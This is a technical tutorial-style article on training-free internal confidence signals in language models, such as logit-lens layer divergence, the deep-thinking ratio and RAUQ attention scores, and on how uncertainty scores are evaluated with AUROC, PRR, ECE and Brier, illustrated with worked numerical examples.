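# Training-free confidence signals from inside language models and their use in uncertainty quantification

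## What an internal confidence signal is and where it enters a pipeline

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so anyone building on an LLM would benefit from a score for how likely each answer is to be wrong. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) methods produce this score. Most of them use the text of the answer or the probability the model gave to each token in it.

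A language model computes more than its text and final token probabilities. Each layer produces a vector that can be converted into a provisional prediction, and each token has a pattern of attention over the tokens before it. An internal confidence signal is a number computed from these vectors or attention patterns. Some methods feed such numbers to a trained probe, a small classifier that learns from answers marked right or wrong. Training-free methods instead use a fixed formula to turn the numbers into a score. Both kinds of method require access to the model's internals, which open-weight models provide and most commercial interfaces do not.

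### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers. To process the question "What is the capital of France?", the model splits it into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many UQ experiments use, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The vector at a token position after a given layer is the hidden state of that position. The model predicts the first token of the answer from the position of the question mark.

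Each layer changes the hidden state by adding to it. The attention heads come first, 32 per layer in this model, and only they move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position up to and including it, then takes the dot product of the query with each key. It scales the results and applies softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, to get attention weights that are positive and sum to one. At the question mark, one head might put 0.6 of its weight on "France" and 0.2 on "capital". The head uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a linear transform of the average to the hidden state.

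The second addition comes from the feed-forward network. It takes the hidden state at this one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result. For layer $\ell$,

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

After the last layer, the output layer normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. A gap between two logits fixes the ratio of the two probabilities: if "It" leads "Paris" by 0.54, it is $e^{0.54} \approx 1.7$ times as probable, say 0.60 against 0.35. A decoding rule picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next. Suppose the answer comes out as "It's Paris", three tokens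 with probabilities 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. (These numbers are invented, like all the others in the France example.)

The output layer accepts any vector of the right length, so we can apply it to the hidden state after an earlier layer, such as layer 20, and see what the model would predict at that point. This technique is called the logit lens, and a family of confidence signals uses it.

### Five steps from answer to action

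A UQ pipeline surrounds the model with a few further operations:

1. Generate the answer, and keep whatever the score will need (token probabilities, hidden states, attention weights, or several alternative answers).
2. Score each token.
3. Combine the token scores into one score for the response.
4. Map that score to a probability of being correct, or compare it with a threshold.
5. Act on the result: answer, abstain, retrieve documents and try again, or escalate to a larger model or a person.

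For "It's Paris", the second step could keep the three probabilities as they are. The third step requires choosing how to reduce them to one score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), the paper behind the Python toolkit uqlm, offers both the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.80, and their minimum, here 0.60. The two differ more as answers get longer. In a fifty-token answer with one doubtful date at 0.10 and every other token at 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.95, while the minimum is 0.10. Neither rule is best on every dataset. In the paper's tests, the minimum did very well on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, and poorly on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

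The section "Turning a score into a probability, a threshold or a guarantee" below covers the fourth step. One of Bouchard and Chauhan's results shows how the last two steps can improve accuracy. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 28% of NQ-Open questions correctly, but 63% of the answers that scored above 0.6 on the best of their sampling-based scorers were correct. Withholding the other answers leaves those questions unanswered, so they base the choice of threshold on how serious a missed error is relative to a false alarm. They suggest blocking low-scoring answers or sending them to a human reviewer. *ReDAct* (2026) studies a different form of escalation for LLM agents, in which a small model defers to a large one.

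Most internal signals enter at the second step, where they replace or adjust the token probabilities. Some enter at the third step and give a response score directly. The last two steps keep the same form, but the new score is on a different scale, so a threshold chosen for the old score no longer works.

### The scores an internal signal has to beat

Three cheap baselines come straight from the token probabilities; *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) gives standard definitions of the length-normalised ones. Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, $0.60 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.513$ in the example. Since every extra token multiplies in another number below one, it penalises a long answer relative to a short one with the same meaning. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging the logarithms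 first:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\Big),$$

with $T$ the number of tokens and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$. For "It's Paris" this gives 1.25, the inverse of the geometric mean of 0.80.

Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens the model did not choose. Entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If the first step gives 0.60 to "It", 0.35 to "Paris" and 0.05 to some other token, its entropy is 0.82. If each of the two later steps puts its remaining probability on a single alternative, their entropies are 0.33 and 0.20, and the mean over the three steps is 0.45.

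Most of that 0.45 comes from the model splitting probability between "It's Paris" and "Paris", which are the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this problem. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to the question, puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, and takes the entropy over the groups. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form a single group, so the semantic entropy is zero. If two of the ten answers were "Lyon", it would be 0.50 (counting answers, without weighting them by probability).

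This requires ten generations instead of one, plus a model to judge entailment. It also misses errors that the model makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. If all ten answers were "Lyon", the score would still be zero. The grouping can also separate answers that agree. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the procedure put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

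### Measuring whether a score is any good

A score discriminates well if it tends to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and it is well calibrated if its values match how often answers are correct. A score can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Five invented answers are enough to compute the usual measures of both.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
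| B | 0.8 | yes |
| C | 0.7 | no |
| D | 0.6 | yes |
| E | 0.3 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The table has six such pairs. The score ranks five of them correctly but puts D and C in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5.

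The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures what happens when the pipeline throws out the least confident answers one after another. Accuracy starts at 0.60. Dropping E raises it to 0.75, dropping D lowers it to 0.67, and dropping C takes it to 1. The average over the whole curve is 0.803. Random rejection would stay at 0.60 on average, and an oracle that drops C and E first would average 0.87. With $A$ for the area under each curve,

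$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.803 - 0.60}{0.87 - 0.60} \approx 0.75.$$

A PRR of one is as good as the oracle, and zero is no better than chance. A negative value means that uncertainty is higher for the good answers, which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls "perverse". Unlike AUROC, PRR does not need a yes-or-no label. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, computes it from a graded quality score. Published values may not be comparable, because the cut-off affects the score. *ReDAct* stops the curve at 50% rejection so that heavy rejection does not inflate the quality figures. With that cut-off, the five answers above score 0.52 instead of 0.75.

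Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each confidence bin, averaged across bins with weights for bin size. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds A to D, whose average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so its gap is zero. The lower bin holds only E, with a gap of 0.3 and a weight of one fifth, so the ECE is 0.06. With five equal bins, the same answers give an ECE of 0.18. An ECE reported without its number of bins is therefore hard to interpret, and on small samples it is close to arbitrary.

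The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and requires no bins. It is 0.158 here (lower is better) and reflects both calibration and discrimination. Assigning 0.6 to every answer would give an ECE of zero, since 60% of the answers are correct, but an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. Halving every confidence in the table would leave AUROC and PRR unchanged but raise the two-bin ECE to 0.27 and the Brier score to 0.26.

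Real scores often fail in this second way. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested perplexity on TriviaQA trivia questions with the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. It had a respectable AUROC of 0.71 but a very poor ECE of 0.74. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 test uncertainty scores against correctness. Of those, 81 report only ranking measures, which would not reveal this kind of failure.

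The same benchmark by Ou and colleagues shows that simple baselines are hard to beat. It ranks sixteen methods over seven measures on four small models that answer without reasoning first. Plain sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities, was the best method that scores an answer from a single generation. Only two methods did better overall, and both sample several answers and analyse how far they agree. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, slightly below perplexity. Farquhar and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for semantic entropy, 0.790 against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, averaged over thirty combinations of task and model. Their answers were full sentences, however. Short answers leave little room for rewording, so grouping them by meaning removes less variation, which probably explains part of the difference (the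 models also differ). For short factual answers, an internal signal that beats semantic entropy may therefore still do worse than sequence probability.

### What "training-free" and "interpretable" cover

A training-free method has no parameters fitted to labelled answers, but it can still involve several other choices. For example, RAUQ, an attention-based method from *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025), needs no labels and selects its attention heads using the attention weights of the answer it is scoring. It still requires choosing a mixing weight between token probability and attention, and a set of layers to draw on. Ou and colleagues correctly classify RAUQ as "post-hoc", their term for methods that update no parameters. Liang and colleagues are also correct to list it among methods with "auxiliary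 structure", their term for anything a score needs beyond the observations themselves, including a choice of heads or a calibration step.

It is less clear whether a method counts as training-free when such settings are chosen using labels. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares detectors for models that take images as well as text. One of them, SVAR, needs a first and a last layer for its attention weights (5 and 18 for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B). Another, GLSim, needs two layers, a number of image patches and a weight. For models without published values, the study searched for the settings with the best AUROC and precision–recall performance on 500 labelled samples. This search used labels, although it didn't train a classifier. It would therefore not meet the stricter definition in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*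 (2026), "requiring no labeled data". Settings found on one model and dataset may not suit another, which is also true of a trained probe, though a probe has far more values to fit.

A training-free signal removes the need for labels to fit a detector, but the fourth step of the pipeline usually still requires them. Turning a raw score into a probability takes a calibration set of labelled answers held back for the purpose, and so does choosing a threshold by its error rate. Bouchard and Chauhan also need graded answers to tune the weights they use to combine several scores.

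"Interpretable" is used even more loosely. *SelfCheck-Eval* credits a score based on word frequencies with "explicit interpretability", apparently because the formula is simple enough to follow. Bouchard and Chauhan are concerned with the number itself, objecting that average negative log probability is unbounded and hard to interpret on its own. With internal signals, people often mean that they can trace a score to a place in the model. Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. The answer included a falcon (the correct answer is gloves and a dagger). At the token "falcon", one head in layer 29 gave little weight to the preceding token, which it otherwise weighted fairly highly. This traces the warning to a single head, but tracing alone cannot show whether the drop in attention had anything to do with why the model erred.

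### Four places to observe uncertainty

Liang and colleagues sort UQ methods by the point in the computation where they take their input. The four points follow the order of the forward pass.

| Observation point | What it contains | What the step to the next point discards |
|---|---|---|
| Component updates | What each attention head and feed-forward network adds, including attention weights | How the total divides among the components |
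| Hidden states | The running sum of those additions | The length of the vector |
| Token distributions | Probabilities over the vocabulary | Differences of wording |
| Meanings | Probabilities over groups of equivalent answers | |

RAUQ also uses token probabilities, but it belongs in the first row because Liang and colleagues place a mixed method at the earliest point it draws on. Perplexity and mean token entropy belong in the third row, and semantic entropy belongs in the fourth. Logit-lens methods start from an intermediate hidden state, but they also belong in the third row because they measure a distribution over tokens.

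Each point carries no more information than the one before it, because it is computed from that point and identical inputs give identical outputs. Adding up the component updates gives the hidden state, the output layer turns the hidden state into a token distribution, and grouping the possible answers gives a distribution over meanings. Each step also loses some information, because different inputs can give the same output. For example, updates of 3 and 1 have the same sum as updates of 2 and 2. Doubling every entry of a hidden state leaves the prediction unchanged because the output layer normalises first, and adding 10 to every logit makes no difference after softmax.

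Whether the loss matters depends on what one wants to know. Suppose a system supplies a document along with the question, and its builder wants to know whether the answer came from the document or from what the model had memorised. Two runs could draw on these different sources and still produce identical token probabilities. No score that uses only the probabilities could tell them apart, but one that uses the component updates might. For judging whether an answer is correct, Liang and colleagues regard all four points as usable, so the choice depends on what each requires. Measuring meanings requires sampling, and using hidden states usually requires labels.

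The ordering only compares observations of the same stretch of computation. The final token distribution does not determine the distribution at layer 20, so a logit-lens score can contain information that perplexity lacks, even though both are in the same row of the table.

Liang and colleagues caution that information can be present without being usable. In their experiment with trained probes, AUROC mostly fell from the first point in the chain to the last, but only by a few hundredths. Semantic entropy is computed at the very end of the chain, yet it can beat a single-pass score taken much earlier. Sampling ten answers uses the model's own computation to show which answers its hidden states lead to, while a fixed formula applied to one hidden state lacks that computation.

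## Measuring how far each layer's prediction is from the final one

Perplexity and entropy use only the token distribution after the last layer. The logit lens gives a distribution after every layer, so a 32-layer model yields 32 per token. The layer-logit divergence is the distance from each of the first 31 distributions to the last. If it is large at layer 28, either the last four layers changed the prediction a lot or the lens decoded layer 28 inaccurately.

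### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

Let $h_t^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at the position that predicts token $t$, and $W_U$ the output layer's matrix. The logit lens computes

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_t^{(\ell)})\big),$$

where norm is the normalisation that the model applies before its output matrix. At the last layer, $\ell = L$, this is the model's actual output distribution.

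*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the final hidden state is $h_t^{(\ell)}$ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets that sum of later additions to zero and computes the prediction from $h_t^{(\ell)}$ alone. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 for GPT-2, where the predicted distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final one across layers.

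Training does not ensure that intermediate states can be read in this way, and in some models they cannot. Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. Even where the lens works, it can systematically favour some tokens. To measure this bias, they averaged the lens's distributions over a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final outputs. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined below). The same gap between the final outputs of Pythia's 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models was 0.0068 bits. In a model like GPT-Neo, much of the layer-logit divergence would therefore come from the lens rather than from the answer at hand.

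The tuned lens improves on the logit lens by fitting a matrix and an offset vector for each layer, which convert that layer's hidden states into the form the output layer expects. They are trained to match the model's own final distribution, so no labelled answers are needed, but a training run is. The original run took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the fitting brings intermediate distributions closer to the final one, a threshold chosen for the logit lens would have to be reset for the tuned lens.

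Even a good lens shows only part of the information in a layer. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of interpretability tools for non-experts, notes that information the model uses later may not appear among the top tokens.

### Why the final normalisation matters

The normalisation is easy to leave out because it is usually separate from the output matrix in code. Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries (*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, 2026). A learned weight then scales each entry.

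Without the division, the length of the hidden state determines how peaked the distribution is. Suppose three tokens have logits of 6, 4 and 3 after normalisation, which gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the raw vector is ten times shorter, the logits become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the probabilities become 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, so the layer's prediction looks much less certain than it is. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the flattening is far worse, since all the unlikely tokens gain probability too. A raw vector that is too long makes the distribution too peaked. Omitting the learned weights can even change which token ranks first. *Backward Lens* (2024) applied the lens to GPT-2's gradients and found that vectors close to zero all produced much the same tokens, and that normalising them first helped.

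The formula also requires a model that normalises the input to each layer but not the running sum, as most current LLMs do. Some older designs normalise the sum after every addition. For a chess-playing network built that way, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) had to keep all the later normalisations and remove only what the later layers add.

Normalisation differs between published formulas. Belrose and colleagues include the final normalisation, as does *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of depth in protein models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) instead uses the normalisation that matches the place where it reads the vector. The rest of this section describes two methods whose formulas have no normalisation: DoLa, from *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), and the deep-thinking ratio, from *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

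If a paper's formula omits the normalisation, that is only weak evidence that the code omitted it too. Liang and colleagues define the readout with the normalisation and then drop it from their notation for brevity. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, recompute the deep-thinking ratio and omit the normalisation from their definition, but include it in their implementation details. Chen and colleagues' formula also omits it, which cannot be literally correct for the last layer, because the models they test normalise before the output matrix. The formula doesn't show whether they normalised the intermediate layers, which could change every divergence they report. For DoLa, at least one open-source implementation passes unnormalised intermediate states to the output matrix.

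### DoLa: contrasting layers to change the answer

DoLa (short for decoding by contrasting layers) uses the divergence to choose the next token, not to score an answer. At each step it applies the output layer to a set of earlier layers and picks the one whose distribution is furthest from the final one. It then subtracts that layer's log probabilities from the final ones, which favours tokens whose probability rose between the two layers. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, because otherwise it could choose an absurd token whose probability rose from almost nothing to slightly more. In Chuang and colleagues' illustration, which concerns the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the higher layers, so the subtraction favours it.

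On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points for four sizes of LLaMA. DoLa fits no parameters, but its range of candidate layers was chosen using a labelled validation set. The upper layers worked best for TruthfulQA, and the lower layers worked best for long passages and step-by-step reasoning.

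For confidence scoring, the preliminary observation behind DoLa matters more than these gains. When LLaMA-7B generated the statement that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year still diverged strongly from the final layer's in the last few layers. Predictions for function words and words copied from the question had settled by the middle layers. *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (2025) found large divergences between early and final layers in passages of mathematical reasoning, and used this divergence as a score of "reasoning depth". Divergence varies with the type of token as well as with any uncertainty about the answer, so an average over a response will partly reflect how many names, numbers and function words it contains.

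### Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits

DoLa and the deep-thinking ratio both measure distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. KL changes when $p$ and $q$ swap places, and it has no upper limit, because a token that $q$ considers almost impossible can make the ratio as large as one likes. JSD avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

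$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = H(m) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit and the maximum is 1, which two distributions reach when they have no token in common.

Take a model that is completing "The capital of France is", with a vocabulary of just three tokens and invented probabilities.

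| | Paris | Lyon | Nice | JSD from the final layer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Layer 24 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Layer 16 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

For layer 24, the average distribution is (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), with an entropy of 1.443 bits. The two distributions being averaged have entropies of 0.569 and 1.522 bits. Subtracting their mean, 1.045, from 1.443 gives a JSD of 0.40. Chen and colleagues count a layer as settled when its JSD is at most 0.5, so layer 24 counts as settled even though "Paris" is its least likely token. Layer 16 is above the threshold because it gives the wrong token a high probability.

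A layer can also fail even when its top token matches the final layer's. If it gives "Paris" 0.10 and spreads the rest over ninety other tokens at 0.01 each, its JSD from a final distribution like the one above is about 0.77. JSD measures how much probability two distributions share, so tracking changes in the top token requires recording them separately. *From Words to Amino Acids* reports the overlap between the most likely tokens alongside a KL divergence for a similar reason.

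The threshold has a simple meaning when the final layer is almost certain. If the final distribution puts all its probability on one token, and an intermediate layer gives that token probability $q$, then

$$\text{JSD} = 1 - \tfrac{1+q}{2}\log_2(1+q) + \tfrac{q}{2}\log_2 q,$$

however the layer distributes the remainder. This equals 0.5 at $q \approx 0.29$. The layer therefore counts as settled once the eventual token has 29% of the probability. For a threshold of 0.25 the figure is 58%, and for 0.75 it is 10%.

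These figures assume base-2 logarithms. Many software libraries use natural logarithms, which cap the JSD at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, and a threshold of 0.5 then corresponds to about 12% instead of 29%. Chen and colleagues do not give the base with their formula, but they must have used base 2, because they report that the ratio still varies between answers at a threshold of 0.75. With natural logarithms, no layer could exceed that threshold, so every token would settle at the first layer and the ratio would always be zero. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026), which compares distributions of answers in the same way, states the base next to the formula.

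### The deep-thinking ratio, step by step

Chen and colleagues proposed the deep-thinking ratio in February 2026 as a measure of how much effort a model puts into its reasoning. It compresses all the divergences in an answer into one number:

1. For each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, compute $D_{t,\ell}$, the JSD between the lens distribution at that layer and the final one.
2. Replace each value by the running minimum, $\bar D_{t,\ell} = \min_{j\le\ell} D_{t,j}$, the smallest divergence up to that layer.
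3. Find the settling depth $c_t$, the first layer where $\bar D_{t,\ell} \le g$, with $g = 0.5$.
4. Count the token as "deep-thinking" if $c_t \ge \lceil \rho L\rceil$, with a depth fraction $\rho = 0.85$. In a 32-layer model, that means settling at layer 28 or later.
5. Divide the number of such tokens by the length of the answer.

The second step is meant to enforce "a strict notion of settling", but it has no effect because the running minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence. Suppose a token's divergence is above 0.5 up to layer 19, dips to 0.45 at layer 20, rises to 0.60 and stays there until layer 28, then drops to 0.30 for good. The token's settling depth is 20 with or without the running minimum, so it does not count as late.

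Yauw and colleagues use a rule that is strict in the intended sense. Their settling layer is the first one after which the divergence stays below the threshold. In this example that is layer 29, so the token would count as late. They apply the rule to three smaller reasoning models, with the same settings of 0.5 and 0.85, and say that the ratio "fires on too many tokens" to be informative on its own. In the two sample answers that Chen and colleagues print, only 14% and 19% of tokens are late. The stricter rule can only add late tokens, so it may explain some of the difference, but the models also differ.

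Yauw and colleagues consider a token crucial to the reasoning if its final hidden state is unusually informative about the correct answer. They also find that 63% to 94% of these tokens settle late. This may not support the ratio, because they do not compare these tokens with a random selection. If most tokens in these models settle late, a random selection would give similar figures.

Both studies use long reasoning traces. For a three-token answer such as "It's Paris", the ratio can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so many answers would tie. Averaging the divergences directly would avoid the ties, but Chen and colleagues report no results for such a score.

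### How closely the ratio follows accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels. The other two were a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each variant answered every question 25 times. For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, they sorted the answers by the ratio, divided them into five equal bins and calculated the accuracy in each bin. They reported the Pearson correlation over these five points, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one.

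| Measure | Mean correlation | Negative in |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 2 of 32 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 of 32 |
| Shorter answers first | 0.594 | 3 of 32 |
| Low token entropy | 0.571 | 4 of 32 |
| Mean log probability | 0.527 | 5 of 32 |

Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's final token distribution. It uses no intermediate layers, so it serves as a baseline for the internal signal. The ratio had the higher correlation in 20 of the 32 settings, including all eight on AIME 2025 but only three of eight on GPQA. The difference between the mean correlations depends on two settings where self-certainty's correlation was strongly negative (the DeepSeek model on GPQA and GPT-OSS-20B at its low level on HMMT). Without them, the means are 0.681 and 0.680.

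Answer length is an even more serious alternative to the ratio. Preferring shorter answers did badly for GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning level, where longer answers were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. In the other 28 settings, it had a mean correlation of 0.75, against 0.68 for the ratio. This comparison favors length because it excludes that model after the results were known, but it suggests that token count might supply much of the signal. Length is also the denominator of the ratio. The correct sample answer has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while the wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The wrong answer therefore contains over five times as many late-settling tokens.

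A correlation over five bin averages is also weak evidence that a score can judge single answers, as UQ requires. For example, one score's bins could have accuracies of 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, and another's 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Both would have a correlation of 1, but if individual answers were ranked by bin, the first would have an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, and the second 0.83. The correlation misses this difference because averaging removes the variation within bins and the correlation does not depend on how steep the line is. Chen and colleagues do not report AUROC in this comparison, so their result cannot be compared with those for perplexity or semantic entropy in the previous section.

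With only five points, two unrelated quantities would also show a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, almost one time in five. Chen and colleagues average over 30 random seeds, which makes the estimates more stable, and 30 positive results out of 32 are hard to attribute to chance, even though the settings overlap in models and questions. The direction of the relationship on these benchmarks is therefore much better established than its strength. Part of the relationship may also reflect differences between questions. If easy questions tend to produce higher ratios, accuracy will rise across the bins even if the ratio does not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues do use the ratio to select among answers to one question, as covered in "Adding the signal to an existing uncertainty pipeline".

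### Changing the threshold, the depth or the distance

Chen and colleagues tested different values of their two settings on one model, GPT-OSS-20B at its high level, and one benchmark, GPQA. With the depth fraction at 0.85, accuracy varied less with the ratio at a threshold of 0.25 than at 0.5 or 0.75. This fits the percentages worked out above. At 0.25, a token whose final prediction is certain counts as unsettled until it has 58% of the probability, so many ordinary tokens presumably end up in the late group. With the threshold at 0.5, accuracy rose with the ratio at depth fractions of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and changing the fraction mainly shifted the ratio's range.

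By the formula, a lower depth fraction widens the band of layers in the late group. In a 32-layer model, 0.80 includes layers 26 to 32, while 0.95 includes only layers 31 and 32. Yet in describing this second test, they write that a lower fraction narrows the band. A few lines later they call 0.90 and 0.95 restrictive, which agrees with the formula. Anyone reproducing the ratio should follow the formula. The check also used graded answers, so the settings 0.5 and 0.85 are supported by labels from only one small part of the evaluation.

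An appendix replaces the JSD with two other distances, for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium level.

| Distance | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance between hidden states | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL from the final to the intermediate distribution | −0.698 | 0.409 |

The main results give 0.862 and 0.941 for what should be the same JSD measurements, so differences of a few hundredths mean little here. The gaps between distances are much larger, but the comparison is not quite fair to KL because Chen and colleagues kept the other settings unchanged, and a threshold of 0.5 is much harder to meet with KL. Layer 24 in the France example has a JSD of 0.40 bits but a KL divergence of 1.65 bits. When the final layer is certain, KL falls to 0.5 bits only once an earlier layer gives the eventual token 71% of the probability, compared with 29% for JSD. A KL-based ratio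 therefore counts many more tokens as late, and a higher threshold might have worked better for it.

Their explanation is that early layers spread probability over many tokens, which can make KL "artificially small". In the direction they use, this spread should make KL larger. If an early layer spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens and the final layer is certain of one, the KL divergence is almost 17 bits. The JSD is still a sensible default because it is bounded, so one badly misread layer can't dominate an average.

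## Scoring an answer from its attention weights

Attention weights come from the same forward pass as the hidden states, and they can be read without a lens because each weight is already a share between 0 and 1. They are difficult to use because there are so many. Llama-3.1 8B produces 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens in an answer, one for each head in each layer. RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification) keeps one weight per token from each layer it uses and combines it with the token's probability.

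### Attention to the preceding token

Most attention heads give little weight to the token directly before the current one, but a few normally give it a lot. Vazhentsev and colleagues noticed that in some of these few heads, the weight drops at incorrect tokens. Their main example is the "falcon" in the portrait of Henry VIII. They show similar drops in Gemma-2 9B when it names Mozart as the composer of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", and in a news summary that includes a ten-month prison term the article never mentions.

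A comparison of good and bad answers on TruthfulQA is better evidence than single examples, which are easy to find among 1,024 heads. The head with the highest average attention to the preceding token attended to it clearly more in answers with an automatic quality score above 0.9 than in those below 0.1. Averaging over all the heads in the layer mostly hid the difference. Good and bad answers differed less in attention to the token two places back, and hardly at all in attention to earlier tokens.

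"Attention to the preceding token" can mean two things. Suppose the answer contains "a falcon". The model predicts "falcon" at the position of "a", so the phrase could mean the weight that "a" gives to itself at that step. It could also mean the weight that "falcon" gives to "a" one step later, when the model predicts the next word. Vazhentsev and colleagues define the weight as attention "during the generation of the i-th token", which fits the first reading, but also as attention from that token to the one before, which fits the second. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq* takes the entries just below the diagonal of an attention matrix. Those are self-attention weights if each row holds the weights used to predict a token, and weights on the previous token if each row holds the weights that the token itself gives. Neither version raises an error, so anyone reimplementing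 RAUQ should check which weights the original code collects.

### The RAUQ algorithm

RAUQ scores a finished answer of $N$ tokens as follows:

1. In each layer, average every head's attention to the preceding token over the answer, and select the head with the highest average.
2. Set the confidence of the first token to its probability, $c_1 = p_1$.
3. For each later token, compute $c_i = \alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$, where $a_i$ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.
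4. Average the negative logarithms to get the layer's score, $u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log c_i$.
5. Take the highest score among the layers in the middle third of the model.

In Llama-3.1 8B, the fifth step covers layers 10 to 22. The head that reacts to "falcon" is in layer 29, so it does not contribute to the score.

Here is an invented three-token answer with $\alpha = 0.2$, the setting for base models. Attention drops at the third token.

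| Token | Probability | Attention | Confidence | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.900 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.592 | 0.524 |
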